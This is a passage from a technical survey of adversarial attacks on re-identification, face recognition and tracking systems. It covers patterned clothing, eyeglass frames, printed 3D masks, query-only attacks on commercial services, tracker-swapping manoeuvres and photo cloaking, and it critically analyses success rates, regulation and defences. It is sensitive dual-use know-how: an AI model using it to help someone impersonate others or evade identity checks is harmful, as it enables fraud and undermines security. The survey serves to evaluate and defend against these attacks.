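A worn pattern also appears in the gallery images, which should make the wearer easier to find: two pictures of the same unusual shirt look alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, looked for a pattern that a re-ID network would represent differently under each camera. With $s$ as the similarity score, their evasion attack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x^{o}, x^{-}) - \beta\, s(x^{o}, x^{+})\big],$$

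where $x^{o}$ and $x^{+}$ show the wearer from the same camera, $x^{-}$ shows them from a different one, and $\beta$ is a weight. All three images contain the pattern. The attack therefore groups images by camera instead of by person. It may stop an operator from following the wearer between cameras, but it does not hide the wearer within one camera's footage. The impersonation version also rewards similarity to the chosen person.

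The attacker needs the model's weights and photographs of themselves taken from beside each surveillance camera, but not access to the system's files. They do not know which images the operator will search with.

Wang and colleagues collected images of 30 people from three cameras on campus streets. Five of these people wore printed patterns at 14 positions, between about 4 and 10 metres from a camera. The researchers ran 100 searches for each position, and the gallery included 12 images of the wearer from the other cameras. They used one network for evasion and another for impersonation.

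| Test | Evasion: wearer still ranked first | Impersonation: target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern added to image files | 4.2% | 68.7% to 78.4% |
| Printed pattern in front of cameras | 25.7% | 47.1% |

The 14 published rates average 25.7%, although the paper gives 27.1%. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper uses inconsistent baselines. Its abstract compares the physical result with 87.9%, the accuracy on ordinary dataset images, but the drops listed for each position imply 100% accuracy without the pattern. With either baseline, the pattern lowered rank-1 accuracy by at least 60 points.

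The attack's success varied widely between positions. At four of them the wearer never ranked first, but at another the wearer ranked first in 80% of searches. The researchers attribute the weaker results to distance and wide angles. Their data only partly support this, since the attack worked every time at one position with an angle of 42 degrees, but failed in 80% of searches at a more distant position with an angle of 38 degrees.

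A simpler explanation is that only five people were tested. Every published rank-1 rate for an individual position is a multiple of 20%, as it would be if all searches for the same person at a position had the same outcome. The 100 searches therefore seem to add little information to a sample of five wearers, and a different result for one wearer would change a position's rate by 20 percentage points.

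### A patch generator tested only on image files

Making a new pattern for every wearer and target takes time. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a generator that produces a patch in a single pass from an image of the wearer and an image of the target. During training, they randomly varied each patch's location, perspective and blur to prepare the patches for physical use. They tested the patches only by pasting them into image files and left physical trials for later work.

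Despite the title, the main evasion results are for pictures of pedestrians. The researchers trained the generator to attack OSNet and also tested its patches on a ResNet-50 not used in training. The table gives mAP on Market-1501.

| Patch | OSNet (known) | ResNet-50 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Natural-looking | 5% | 43% |

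The random patch serves as a control and shows that covering part of the person accounts for only a small share of the drop in accuracy. The natural-looking patch, made with a diffusion model to attract less notice, was much less effective against the unseen network. Both networks were trained on the same images with the same losses, so a real black-box target could be harder to fool than this ResNet-50. Making the patch three times smaller also weakened the attack, raising mAP under attack from 0.3% to 60%.

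These scores probably overstate how well the patch would work when worn. The evasion loss only moves a patched image away from a clean image of the same person, and the published example changes only the probe. On a street, both the probe and the gallery images would show the patch. When Claudel and colleagues mapped which parts of a face image activated the network, the patch dominated nearly everything else. Such a patch could make its wearer easier to find when it appears in both images, a problem *advPattern* was designed to avoid.

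For impersonation, the researchers used face images and counted a success when the similarity to the target passed a threshold. The attack succeeded 54% of the time with a ResNet-50 and 27% with FaceNet. Under FaceNet, the patched faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the person's own face and 0.48 to the target's. A verification system that compares one pair might accept such a face as the target, but a search through a gallery containing both people would usually rank the actual person first.

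### Eyeglass frames and three-dimensional face patches

Printed eyeglass frames were an early physical attack on face recognition. Claudel and colleagues report that Sharif and colleagues' 2016 frames achieved success rates of up to 97% for dodging and 75% for impersonation. In Claudel and colleagues' own comparison of impersonation attacks, however, the same method scored 9.1%. Part of the difference may come from the kind of system attacked, since Wang and colleagues list the frames among attacks on classifiers.

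Later work tried to make the frames fool unknown networks. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, allowed only patterns that a face-generating network could produce, so the frames showed pieces of realistic eyes and skin. With ArcFace as the surrogate, digital versions of these frames impersonated the target on CosFace for 58% of CelebA-HQ pairs. Frames made with a generator trained on cars still fooled ArcFace in 98.5% of cases but CosFace in only 9.5%. Different face networks apparently respond more similarly to facial features than to arbitrary patterns.

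Their physical trial was very small, with one volunteer wearing frames for three targets. For each target, the researchers took 100 still images from a frontal video. The average cosine similarity to the target was between 0.12 and 0.27 on CosFace, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on FaceNet. These averages were higher than those of an older method in five of six comparisons. But the paper gives no success rates for this trial, and none of the averages reaches the 0.4 threshold from the earlier example.

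Yang and colleagues argue that trials like this are hard to compare because each team uses its own printer, volunteers, room and lighting. They therefore built a simulator that reconstructs a 3D face from one photograph, adds a patch, and renders the face in different poses and lighting. Their test set covers 200 people and 37,600 rendered images. They also used the simulator to optimise new glasses, which five volunteers then wore in front of a camera to impersonate one person from the LFW dataset.

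The camera trial measured the glasses' success against CosFace, but the paper does not state which network was used to design them. The table therefore includes two simulated results for LFW.

| What varied | Simulation, built on CosFace | Simulation, built on ArcFace | In front of a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tilted up or down | 87.2% | 32.3% | 64.6% |
| Head turned left or right | 98.1% | 42.3% | 69.4% |
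| Lighting | 98.6% | 47.1% | 72.4% |

Glasses built on CosFace had success rates 23 to 29 points lower on camera than in simulation. Those built on ArcFace worked much better on camera than in simulation, which seems unlikely. The simulator did correctly predict the order of the three conditions and that the new glasses would beat those of Xiao and colleagues, which succeeded between 42% and 58% of the time in the same camera trial. It seems more reliable for comparing attacks than for estimating how often one will succeed.

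Two features of the test made the attack easier. The head turned by at most 15 degrees, and the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on LFW, which a bank or phone maker might consider too lenient. Photographs of the wearers passed a commercial check for a live face 85.5% of the time, but the paper does not report how often an attempt passed both that check and the face comparison.

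In simulation, difficult views made impersonation less successful but dodging more successful. When glasses designed using CosFace were tested against ArcFace under lighting changes alone, impersonation succeeded 54.0% of the time and dodging 87.8%. When pose also changed, impersonation fell to 31.3% and dodging rose to 95.4%. This fits the geometry of embeddings, since a poor view turns an embedding in an unplanned direction.

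The position of the patch also matters. A hat leaves most of the facial features unchanged, and hat patches built on CosFace succeeded in 9% to 12% of simulated impersonations on ArcFace, compared with 29% to 49% for patches on a face mask.

### Identity transfer by movement

An attacker can also mislead a tracker through movement alone. In an attack Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, the attacker walks close to a target and sharply changes speed. The tracker's Kalman filter assumes steady motion, so it predicts the attacker's box in the wrong place, ideally on top of the target. The matching step may then assign the attacker's ID number to the target.

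An example with SORT's overlap cost shows how this works. If two boxes are 50 pixels wide, equally tall and $s$ pixels apart, the cost of matching them is

$$1 - \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{2s}{50+s},$$

where IoU is the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The attacker has just stopped at position 0, with the target at position 10. From the attacker's earlier speed, the tracker predicts the attacker at position 20.

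| Predicted position of the target | Cost of the correct pairing | Cost of the swapped pairing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (exact) | 0.57 + 0 = 0.57 | 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67 | Correct |
| 6 (4 pixels behind) | 0.57 + 0.15 = 0.72 | 0.21 + 0.33 = 0.55 | Identities swap |

This cost obeys the triangle inequality, so when a tracker that minimises only the total predicts the target exactly, the swap cannot lower that total. The attacker's movement brings the totals with and without the swap close together, and small errors in predicting the target, which ordinary walking constantly causes, can then decide the outcome.

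The strongest version of the attack recalculates the best next step for every frame. Tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, used 100 random starts in each of three pedestrian scenes. The path was computed against SORT, and every tracker received perfect detection boxes. SORT transferred the identity in every pedestrian run, but in only 83% of runs where the attacker and target were cars. The other five trackers, which were not used to compute the path, transferred it in 45% to 93% of the pedestrian runs.

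In the real trials, members of the research team performed two simple manoeuvres based on a sudden change of speed, both below a rooftop camera and in front of a camera on a car. The next table shows the rooftop results. The rates in brackets are for people whose paths crossed without an attack. In simulation, this no-attack rate was 0% for all six trackers.

| Tracker | Compares appearance | Simulation | Camera, similar clothes | Camera, different clothes |
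|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | No | 89% | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | No | 92% | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 93% | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74% | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 84% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The gap between the simulated and physical results is even larger than it looks, because the physical trials used a looser standard for success. An attack in simulation succeeded only if the two people swapped ID numbers and kept them, while a physical trial only required one person's number to move to the other.

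The paper's headline figure of "up to 45%" for real trials leaves out two higher results. OC-SORT transferred the identity in 66.6% of 15 attempts with two cars in an empty car park. DeepSORT did so in 50% to 75% of attempts with pedestrians, but it also mistook people for each other in 22.5% to 40% of crossings without an attack. The manoeuvres clearly made DeepSORT worse, but its error rate without an attack was already a reason for an operator not to rely on it.

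Robust embeddings alone would not remove this weakness. SORT, ByteTrack and OC-SORT used no embeddings in these tests. In the other trackers, the embedding network receives unaltered images, and training it to resist altered pixels does not help it tell apart two people in similar clothes. When two boxes overlap, each also contains part of the other person. DeepSORT, whose matching cost uses appearance alone, had the highest rates with pedestrians.

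Comparing appearance well still helps a tracker when people look different. Different clothes halved Deep OC-SORT's failure rate in the rooftop trial. StrongSORT resisted almost every manoeuvre in the real trials, which the researchers attribute partly to a Kalman filter that adapts its uncertainty. But it failed in 84% of the simulated surveillance runs, in which both people looked the same and the attacker followed an optimised path.

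A tracker with a transfer rate of zero can still lose the person it was following. In the surveillance trials, StrongSORT gave the attacker a new track number in 60% of attempts and BoT-SORT did so in 80%. That is a success for someone who only wants to break their own track, and it required none of the video editing that the tracklet-switch attack depends on.

### Posters that draw a tracker away

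An adversarial pattern can also be in the background instead of on the person. Wiyatno and Xu attacked GOTURN, a single-object tracker, with textures for posters. As the target walks past, the tracker's box moves to the poster and stays there. They created the textures entirely in simulation, with full access to the tracker's weights.

In the physical test, a 50-inch indoor television displayed the textures while a drone filmed people, and the camera images were adjusted for colour. The tracker locked onto the texture in 57 of 80 runs when the drone was stationary, but in only 6 of 18 runs when it followed the person. The drone's momentum often carried the person back into the tracker's view, and the drone's movement also added blur and reflections missing from the simulation.

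The trial shows that an object in the background can disrupt tracking, but it provides little evidence about learned similarity metrics, because GOTURN computes the box's coordinates directly from two image crops without measuring the distance between embeddings.

### Sample sizes and replication

The trials differ greatly in size, and the number of attempts often exaggerates how much independent evidence they contain.

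| Trial | People or vehicles | Scene | Attempts | Knowledge of the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned clothing, 2019 | 5 wearers | 3 street cameras, 14 positions | 100 searches per position | Full |
| Eyeglass frames, 2021 | 1 wearer, 3 targets | Frontal video | 100 video frames per target | None |
| Three-dimensional glasses, 2022 | 5 wearers, 1 target | Controlled poses and lighting | Not stated | Not stated |
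| Walking manoeuvres, 2025 | Members of the research team | Rooftop camera, car in a car park | 40 per manoeuvre or car scene | None |
| Driving manoeuvre, 2025 | 2 cars | Roadside camera in a car park | 15 | None |
| Poster textures, 2019 | People absent from the training data | Indoor television and drone | 80 stationary, 18 following | Full |

The movement and poster trials at least count separate attempts, but their margins of error are wide. A 45% success rate in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 62%, and 6 successes in 18 runs with one between 13% and 59%. None of the 40 attempts against StrongSORT succeeded, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

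Impersonation with printed glasses has the strongest evidence of replication. Teams reported it against different networks in 2016 and 2022, and the 2021 trial raised similarity to the target but did not measure whether impersonation succeeded. The 2022 trial also repeated the 2021 method with five new wearers, but this repetition was not independent because the two papers share three authors.

The 2026 patch tests do not replicate the clothing result because nobody wore the patches and, most importantly, the test images differed in whether the gallery also showed the pattern. The walking trial tested six trackers on the same recordings, so the effect is not limited to one program, but the trial does not establish whether other people could produce it elsewhere. A useful repetition would need walkers from outside the research team, a busier scene, and the same crossings without the manoeuvre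 for comparison.

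## Tests of deployed systems, incident reports and the consequences of failure

An attacker faces obstacles in a commercial product that are absent from a laboratory model. The vendor keeps the network's weights secret and chooses how to crop the image. Many products also run a liveness check, which tests whether a live face is in front of the camera.

### Attacks that use only a service's answers

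Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, attacked face systems through queries alone. They began with an image that the system already accepted, such as the target's own photograph, moved it in small random steps towards the attacker's photograph and kept a step only if the system still reported a match. In symbols, they looked for the image $x^*$ that solves

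$$\min_{x^*}\ \|x^*-x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x^*, x^b)=1,$$

where $x$ is the attacker's photograph, $x^b$ is the target's, and $C$ is the verification rule, which gives 1 for a match. Every image the method keeps is a match, so a success rate would be uninformative. What counts is how much visible change remains when the queries run out.

Purely random steps would rarely work, because almost all run at right angles to the line between the two photographs. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of tries needed for one improvement grows with the square of the number of pixel values, so they bias every step towards the attacker's photograph.

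They tested three research models on 500 pairs of faces and Tencent's face comparison service on 10 pairs. The table converts the average errors for impersonation into a typical change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Target | After 1,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| CosFace | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| ArcFace | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Tencent's service | Not reported | 12.9 |

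The commercial service was harder to fool than ArcFace. After 10,000 queries, the attack images for the service still carried about as much change as those for ArcFace did after 1,000. Two older methods left a change of about 33 levels, and another produced no matching image within the limit. Dong and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 90 for the service, so a customer with a stricter setting might be safer. The service compared uploaded files, and the paper describes no liveness check. Three of the paper's authors worked at Tencent's AI laboratory, but the paper mentions no change to the product.

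Vendors limit how fast a customer can send queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists limits of 20 a minute on the free tier of Microsoft's Azure, 10 a second by default on its paid tiers, and about 3 a second on the commercial plans of Face++, a Chinese face recognition service. These limits do little to stop an attacker with one valuable target, because sending 10,000 queries would take just over eight hours on Azure's free tier, about 56 minutes on Face++ and about 17 minutes on Azure's paid tiers.

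*Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) adds that so many queries may make administrators suspicious. Dong and colleagues adjusted the pull so that about one step in five succeeded. Roughly 8,000 of 10,000 queries would therefore probably return non-matches, a pattern that should be easy to spot. However, a bank that buys face comparison from a vendor would not see queries sent through another customer's account. A phone that requires a passcode after a few failures is much better protected.

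### Printed masks against phones and door systems

A flat printed pattern has no facial depth and looks wrong in infrared images, so products with depth or infrared sensors can easily detect it. Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore printed three-dimensional pieces that cover the eyes and nose (*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, 2023).

The team kept each piece within the range of shapes and colours found in a statistical model of human faces, which made the pieces smoother and better at fooling unfamiliar networks. In a digital test with ArcFace as the surrogate, these pieces impersonated the victim on one commercial service for 87.0% of pairs, compared with 75.0% for pieces made without the face model and 36.3% for the better of two flat patterns.

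Yang and colleagues used 50 pairs of attacker and victim in the physical test. On recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, the average similarity rose from 8.5–24.1% to 74.9–84.2%. The team gives no physical success rate for these services. Four separate liveness services each passed between 41 and 48 of the 50 masks.

They also tested two phones and two access-control systems, all with depth cameras and active liveness checks. They report results for each stage on one of these devices, where 33 of 50 attackers scored above the face-match threshold and 23 of those also passed the liveness check. The check stopped about 30% of the attackers who had fooled the face comparison, while the liveness services stopped only 4% to 18% of the masks. The device's extra sensors may explain the difference.

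It is unclear how much of this success came from optimisation, because the design process started from the victim's own facial shape and skin. In a digital test, starting from these features instead of random noise raised success against a commercial service from 45.3% to 84.8%. The finished piece is therefore partly an ordinary mask of the victim. A printed piece with the victim's features but no optimisation would have been a useful control, but the paper reports none. The team also concentrated on liveness services that need no action from the user, so the results provide little evidence about services that ask people to blink or turn their heads.

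### A phone screen in front of a camera

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial face recognition camera with patterns on a smartphone screen. Five volunteers whom the camera normally recognised held the phone near their mouths. For each attack method, the team used three surrogate face models to make five patterns per volunteer and tried each pattern five times.

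The two versions of their method stopped the camera from naming the right person in 56% and 48% of trials. Three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28%. All five rates are multiples of 4%, or one pattern in 25, so repeated trials may have added as little information here as in the patterned-clothing test. The sample for each method would then be 25 patterns instead of 125 trials, and the 56% would be compatible with a true rate between about 37% and 73%.

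One version of the attack drops a smoothness constraint that matters less on a screen than in print. Leonenkova and colleagues argue that this allows more varied patterns, but it did not make the attack stronger. The version with the constraint scored the 56% on the camera and also lowered the similarity scores further on Face++ and MobileFaceNet. Leonenkova and colleagues also state that the person is still "correctly detected" with a blank screen or a random pattern, but they give no numbers, and this could mean only that the camera found a face.

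At a door, this attack only keeps an authorised person out. It would matter more if the camera were used to identify banned visitors, although a guard would probably notice someone holding a phone over their mouth.

| Test | Product | Attempts | Liveness check | Result | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Face comparison service | 10 pairs, up to 10,000 queries each | None described | Match with a typical change of 12.9 levels | None reported |
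| Yang and colleagues | Four liveness services | 50 pairs | On | 41 to 48 of 50 passed | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Two phones, two access-control systems | 50 pairs on one device, 10 on each of the others | On | 23 of 50; 6, 7 and 3 of 10 | None reported; makers unnamed |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | Face recognition camera | 25 patterns per method, five trials each | Maker's defences not tested | 48% and 56% | Team informed the maker; no reply reported |

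The small samples leave wide margins. Three passes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%.

### Cloaking photographs to avoid recognition

The same techniques can protect people from unwanted recognition. A cloaking tool adds noise to a person's photograph before they post it. If a company later copies the photograph into a face database, the company's system should fail to match it to new pictures of that person. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) were early cloaking tools.

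In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) survey 112 ways of hiding identity, including worn accessories and cameras that never record an identifiable face. They argue that the choice among these depends mainly on whom one trusts. A digital cloak leaves the original photograph identifiable to anyone who obtains it. Their definition of de-identification also requires the face to be unrecognisable to people, which a cloak is not designed to achieve.

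A cloak has to keep working long after the photograph is public. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* and pointed out that a photograph's owner cannot improve the cloak on copies that others have already taken, while the company can wait for a better model and process its whole collection again.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 methods from 2021 to 2026 and suggests that many published success rates were too high. A deployed system normally finds the face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth lie in standard positions, and then crops it. Only one of the 13 methods was tested on images prepared this way. Most of the others were tested on whole photographs shrunk to the network's input size or on a box cropped around the face.

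Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same protected photographs with and without this alignment. The table gives the share of photographs that the system failed to match to the owner. The four older models come from the networks typically used in this research, and none of the attacks used the three newer ones as surrogates. The revised cloaks include the alignment step in the optimisation.

| Cloak | Older models, whole photograph | Older models, aligned face | Newer models, whole photograph | Newer models, aligned face |
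|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Momentum attack, revised | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise concentrated where it matters most | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Concentrated noise, revised | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

Noise lost outside the crop explains little of the drop. Alignment enlarges the face by a factor of 1.28, so the network samples the noise at different points from those the attacker optimised it for. Moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the small input image, with nothing else changed, lowered the momentum attack's success on one model by 55.5 percentage points.

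Cloaks performed about as poorly against commercial services as they did in the test on aligned faces. On Face++, the momentum cloak protected 13.1% of photographs, compared with 13.0% in the test on aligned faces and 72.0% in the test on whole photographs. On Amazon's service, two cloaks that had scored 100% and 72% on whole photographs protected 18% and 8%. The revised optimisation raised protection rates on Face++ by 27.3 and 43.4 percentage points. A photograph cloaked with an unrevised method may therefore give its owner little protection against a current service.

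Ten of the 13 methods also used the same four thresholds, which should give a false accept rate of about 1%. On whole photographs, the actual rates were between 2.3% and 5.4%, which makes impersonation easier. With corrected thresholds, the measured impersonation success of two published methods fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. If Ahmadieh and Karimian used the same thresholds in their diffusion attack, this may partly explain why MobileFace accepted 13.6% of their unaltered CelebA-HQ faces. Vendors' documented thresholds can also be wrong. At the threshold Face++ documents for a false accept rate of 0.1%, it accepted 1.7% of 300 pairs of different people, and the documented rate is outside the margin of error.

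Many cloaks work by impersonation, but successful impersonation is a doubtful measure of privacy. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports the average similarity between its protected photographs and a chosen other person on Face++ and Aliyun, another commercial service. An average does not show how many photographs crossed the threshold, and a face can match the chosen person while still matching its owner. Wei and colleagues require that a protected face match nobody. Otherwise, a search for the owner could lead to the person whose face the tool imitated.

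A strong cloak also has to work on every photograph. If each cloaked photograph has an 84% chance of avoiding a match and a database holds ten of them, the chance that all ten avoid a match is about 17%, assuming the results are independent. Results for photographs of the same person are probably somewhat positively correlated, which would raise the figure.

### Real fraud and the difficulty of recognising an adversarial attack

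Kilany and Mahfouz divide attacks on face verification into spoofing (masks, glasses and replayed video), adversarial noise and digital manipulation. For judging real incidents, it matters more whether the attacker optimised the input to fool a face network or copied the victim's appearance. Optimised glasses and noise exploit the network's errors, whereas an ordinary mask, a replayed video or a deepfake shows the system a good likeness of the victim. Attackers can deliver either kind by injection, which replaces the camera's picture with a file.

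Two well-known frauds relied on facial likeness. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2021 that two people in Shanghai had turned photographs into moving video and bypassed a phone's camera to feed it into a government tax system. They issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. In February 2024, CNN reported that, according to Hong Kong police, fraudsters had used deepfakes at least 20 times to pass face checks with stolen identity cards. They used the cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. Neither report describes a pattern optimised against a face-recognition network.

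These frauds give some reason to doubt Kilany and Mahfouz's claim that adversarial attacks are the most dangerous kind, at least for remote identity checks. An attacker who can already inject a convincing video of the victim gains little by adding optimised noise, which takes more skill and may fail on an unknown model.

Criminals could use adversarial inputs without anyone noticing. A successful impersonation appears in the log as an ordinary match with an acceptable score, and successful dodging leaves no match to investigate. Faint adversarial noise may be lost if the operator compresses the image, and is certainly lost if the operator keeps only the embedding. Investigators who seize an optimised mask might take it for an ordinary one unless they test it on the system it fooled. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks do not happen.

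### Consequences in each setting

The harm from a wrong match depends on what follows. The table separates documented events and tests from what one can only infer about attacks.

| Setting and error | Check that could stop it | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera search misses a wanted person | Searches with other images and other cameras | Laboratory attacks on rankings | Escape from a real search |
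| Camera search names an innocent person | Evidence that does not come from the search | Wrongful arrest without an attack | Wrongful arrest caused by an attack |
| Bank accepts an impostor | Registered device, passcode, delay before large transfers | Fraud with deepfakes | Fraud with optimised images |
| Border gate accepts an impostor | Officer who compares the face with the passport | Mask tests on other products | Entry with an optimised mask |
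| System rejects the right person | Passcode or member of staff | Test with a phone screen | Deliberate lockout |
| Operator follows the wrong person | Comparison with an image from the start of the track | Staged walking trials | Loss of a real suspect |
| Vehicle predicts the wrong path | Lidar or radar, and braking that does not rely on identity | Fatal crash without an attack | Crash caused by an attack |

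Human review works better against false matches than against missed ones, because when the system misses a person, the reviewer has nothing to check. Reviewers can still accept a false match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a face search linked a shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him from a set of photographs. The contractor had seen the theft only on the video, and police had included Williams in the set because of the search, so the second check was not independent. Under a settlement reached in 2024, Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

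In banking, a false reject can matter as much as a false accept. A rejected customer usually verifies their identity another way, such as with a passcode or through a call centre, so an attacker who can cause rejections on purpose may be able to choose the weaker check. At a border, someone whose face fails to match their own passport is sent to an officer. An attacker would gain more by evading a search for wanted travellers, and the officer might never learn that the search had missed them.

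Wang and colleagues give hypothetical examples of how an identity transfer in a tracking system could cause harm, such as by leading to a wrongful accusation or letting a criminal escape. They also describe how the error could spread in a driving system such as Baidu's Apollo, which predicts a person's path from the past positions stored in their track.

Suppose a pedestrian is 3 metres from a car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second when the tracker mistakenly gives them the position history of a neighbour who was walking parallel to the road. The car estimates speed from the last second of positions. Half a second later, half of those positions are still the neighbour's, so the estimated speed towards the road is only 0.75 metres per second. The pedestrian is now 2.25 metres from the car's path, and the software predicts that they will reach it in 3 seconds, when the true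 time is 1.5. The error disappears one second after the swap, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in that time.

Lost tracking history contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No attack was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her almost six seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. The car's human operator was looking at a phone. The car had radar and lidar as well as cameras, so extra sensors help only if they can trigger braking without relying on the same track history.

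### Legal duties and standard tests

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Technical measures must address, where appropriate, several threats, including inputs designed to cause model errors, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article sets no perturbation budget, maximum success rate or test method.

The duty covers only some of these systems. Annex III of the Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, which includes searching a database for a face from a street camera. That entry excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank. EU payment rules separately require banks to keep the probability of accepting the wrong person very low. Re-ID is harder to classify because a network may use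 build or posture as well as clothing, which is not a bodily characteristic. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate type-approval law.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it considers the rule disproportionate. The exception could remove the second reviewer in settings where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

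None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's robustness requirement may also weaken privacy tools. Wei and colleagues cite the Act's concern about the misuse of facial data as a reason to develop de-identification. But when a provider makes a face search resistant to adversarial noise, as Article 15 requires, the search also resists cloaked photographs.

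ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the main international standard for testing physical attacks. It covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a mask, photograph or screen. For each type of object, the tester reports how often the liveness check passes it as genuine and how often the complete system accepts the impostor. By these measures, the textured masks would have error rates of 82% to 96% on the four liveness services and 46% on the device tested with 50 pairs. The standard sets no pass mark. A laboratory that tests only ordinary masks and replayed video learns little about optimised versions.

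That standard does not cover an altered file uploaded to a service, because nobody presents anything to a camera. A 2024 European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injected images. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a long-standing evaluation of face verification that measures errors on ordinary photographs. Its 2023 evaluation of liveness software covered presentation attacks. NIST's 2025 guide to adversarial machine learning classifies evasion attacks and defences but does not set a test that face recognition products must pass.

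## Trials of defences

A defence can look strong if it is tested with attacks built for the undefended system. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has access to the defended system, including any filter or detector in front of it, and optimises against the whole of it.

If an operator rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 16 before computing the embedding, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and I-FGSM takes no step. The attacker can still compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the result with the rounding in place. Bouniot and colleagues note that classifier defences that hide the gradient have remained vulnerable to attacks designed against them.

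Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's strength, because someone may find a better attack. Certified bounds give a lower limit, but the published ones cover only very small changes.

### Retraining on a fixed set of attacked images

Bai and colleagues tried to produce what they call a metric-preserving network:

1. Train a re-ID network in the normal way.
2. Use each training image in turn as the probe and run the metric attack on the network.
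3. Add the attacked images to the originals and train a new network on both.
4. Use the new network in place of the old one.

Retraining raised mAP from 0.367 to 74.14 on the gallery attacked through the first ResNet-50. Clean mAP fell only from 77.52 to 76.69, although that of the triplet-trained network fell further, from 67.86 to 59.87. The retrained ResNet-50 also scored between 70.5 and 72.7 on galleries attacked through the other three networks.

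All these attacks on the gallery used the undefended networks, so the results don't show how the retrained network performs when it is attacked directly. Bouniot and colleagues reproduced the retraining and attacked the retrained network directly, changing the probes instead of the gallery. The table gives mAP on Market-1501 using Euclidean distance and an attack budget of 5. It also includes two versions of their own defence, which attacks the network throughout training.

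| Network | Clean | Single-guide attack | Self-metric attack | Furthest-negative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Retrained on fixed attacked images | 70.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Attacked during training, self-metric | 68.1 | 21.7 | 25.9 | 11.8 |
| Attacked during training, furthest-negative | 70.0 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 16.8 |

The retrained network was as vulnerable as the undefended one. It had probably learned to resist the noise that fools the old network, but a new attack uses the new network's gradients.

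### Attacking the network as it learns

Online adversarial training computes new attacks on the current network at every step. For a classifier, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the training loss. In Bouniot and colleagues' version for re-ID, a metric attack chooses $\delta$, and the network then learns from the attacked images.

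Adversarial training is harder for a similarity metric than for a classifier. Attacking a classifier requires only an image and its label, while most metric attacks also need guide images, including some of the same person. Market-1501 has 12,936 training images of 750 people, or about 17 each. If everyone had the same number, an image in a random batch of 32 would share the batch with another image of the same person only about 4% of the time. Bouniot and colleagues therefore draw the guides separately from the training set. Their stronger version uses four images of the same person and one distant image of someone else.

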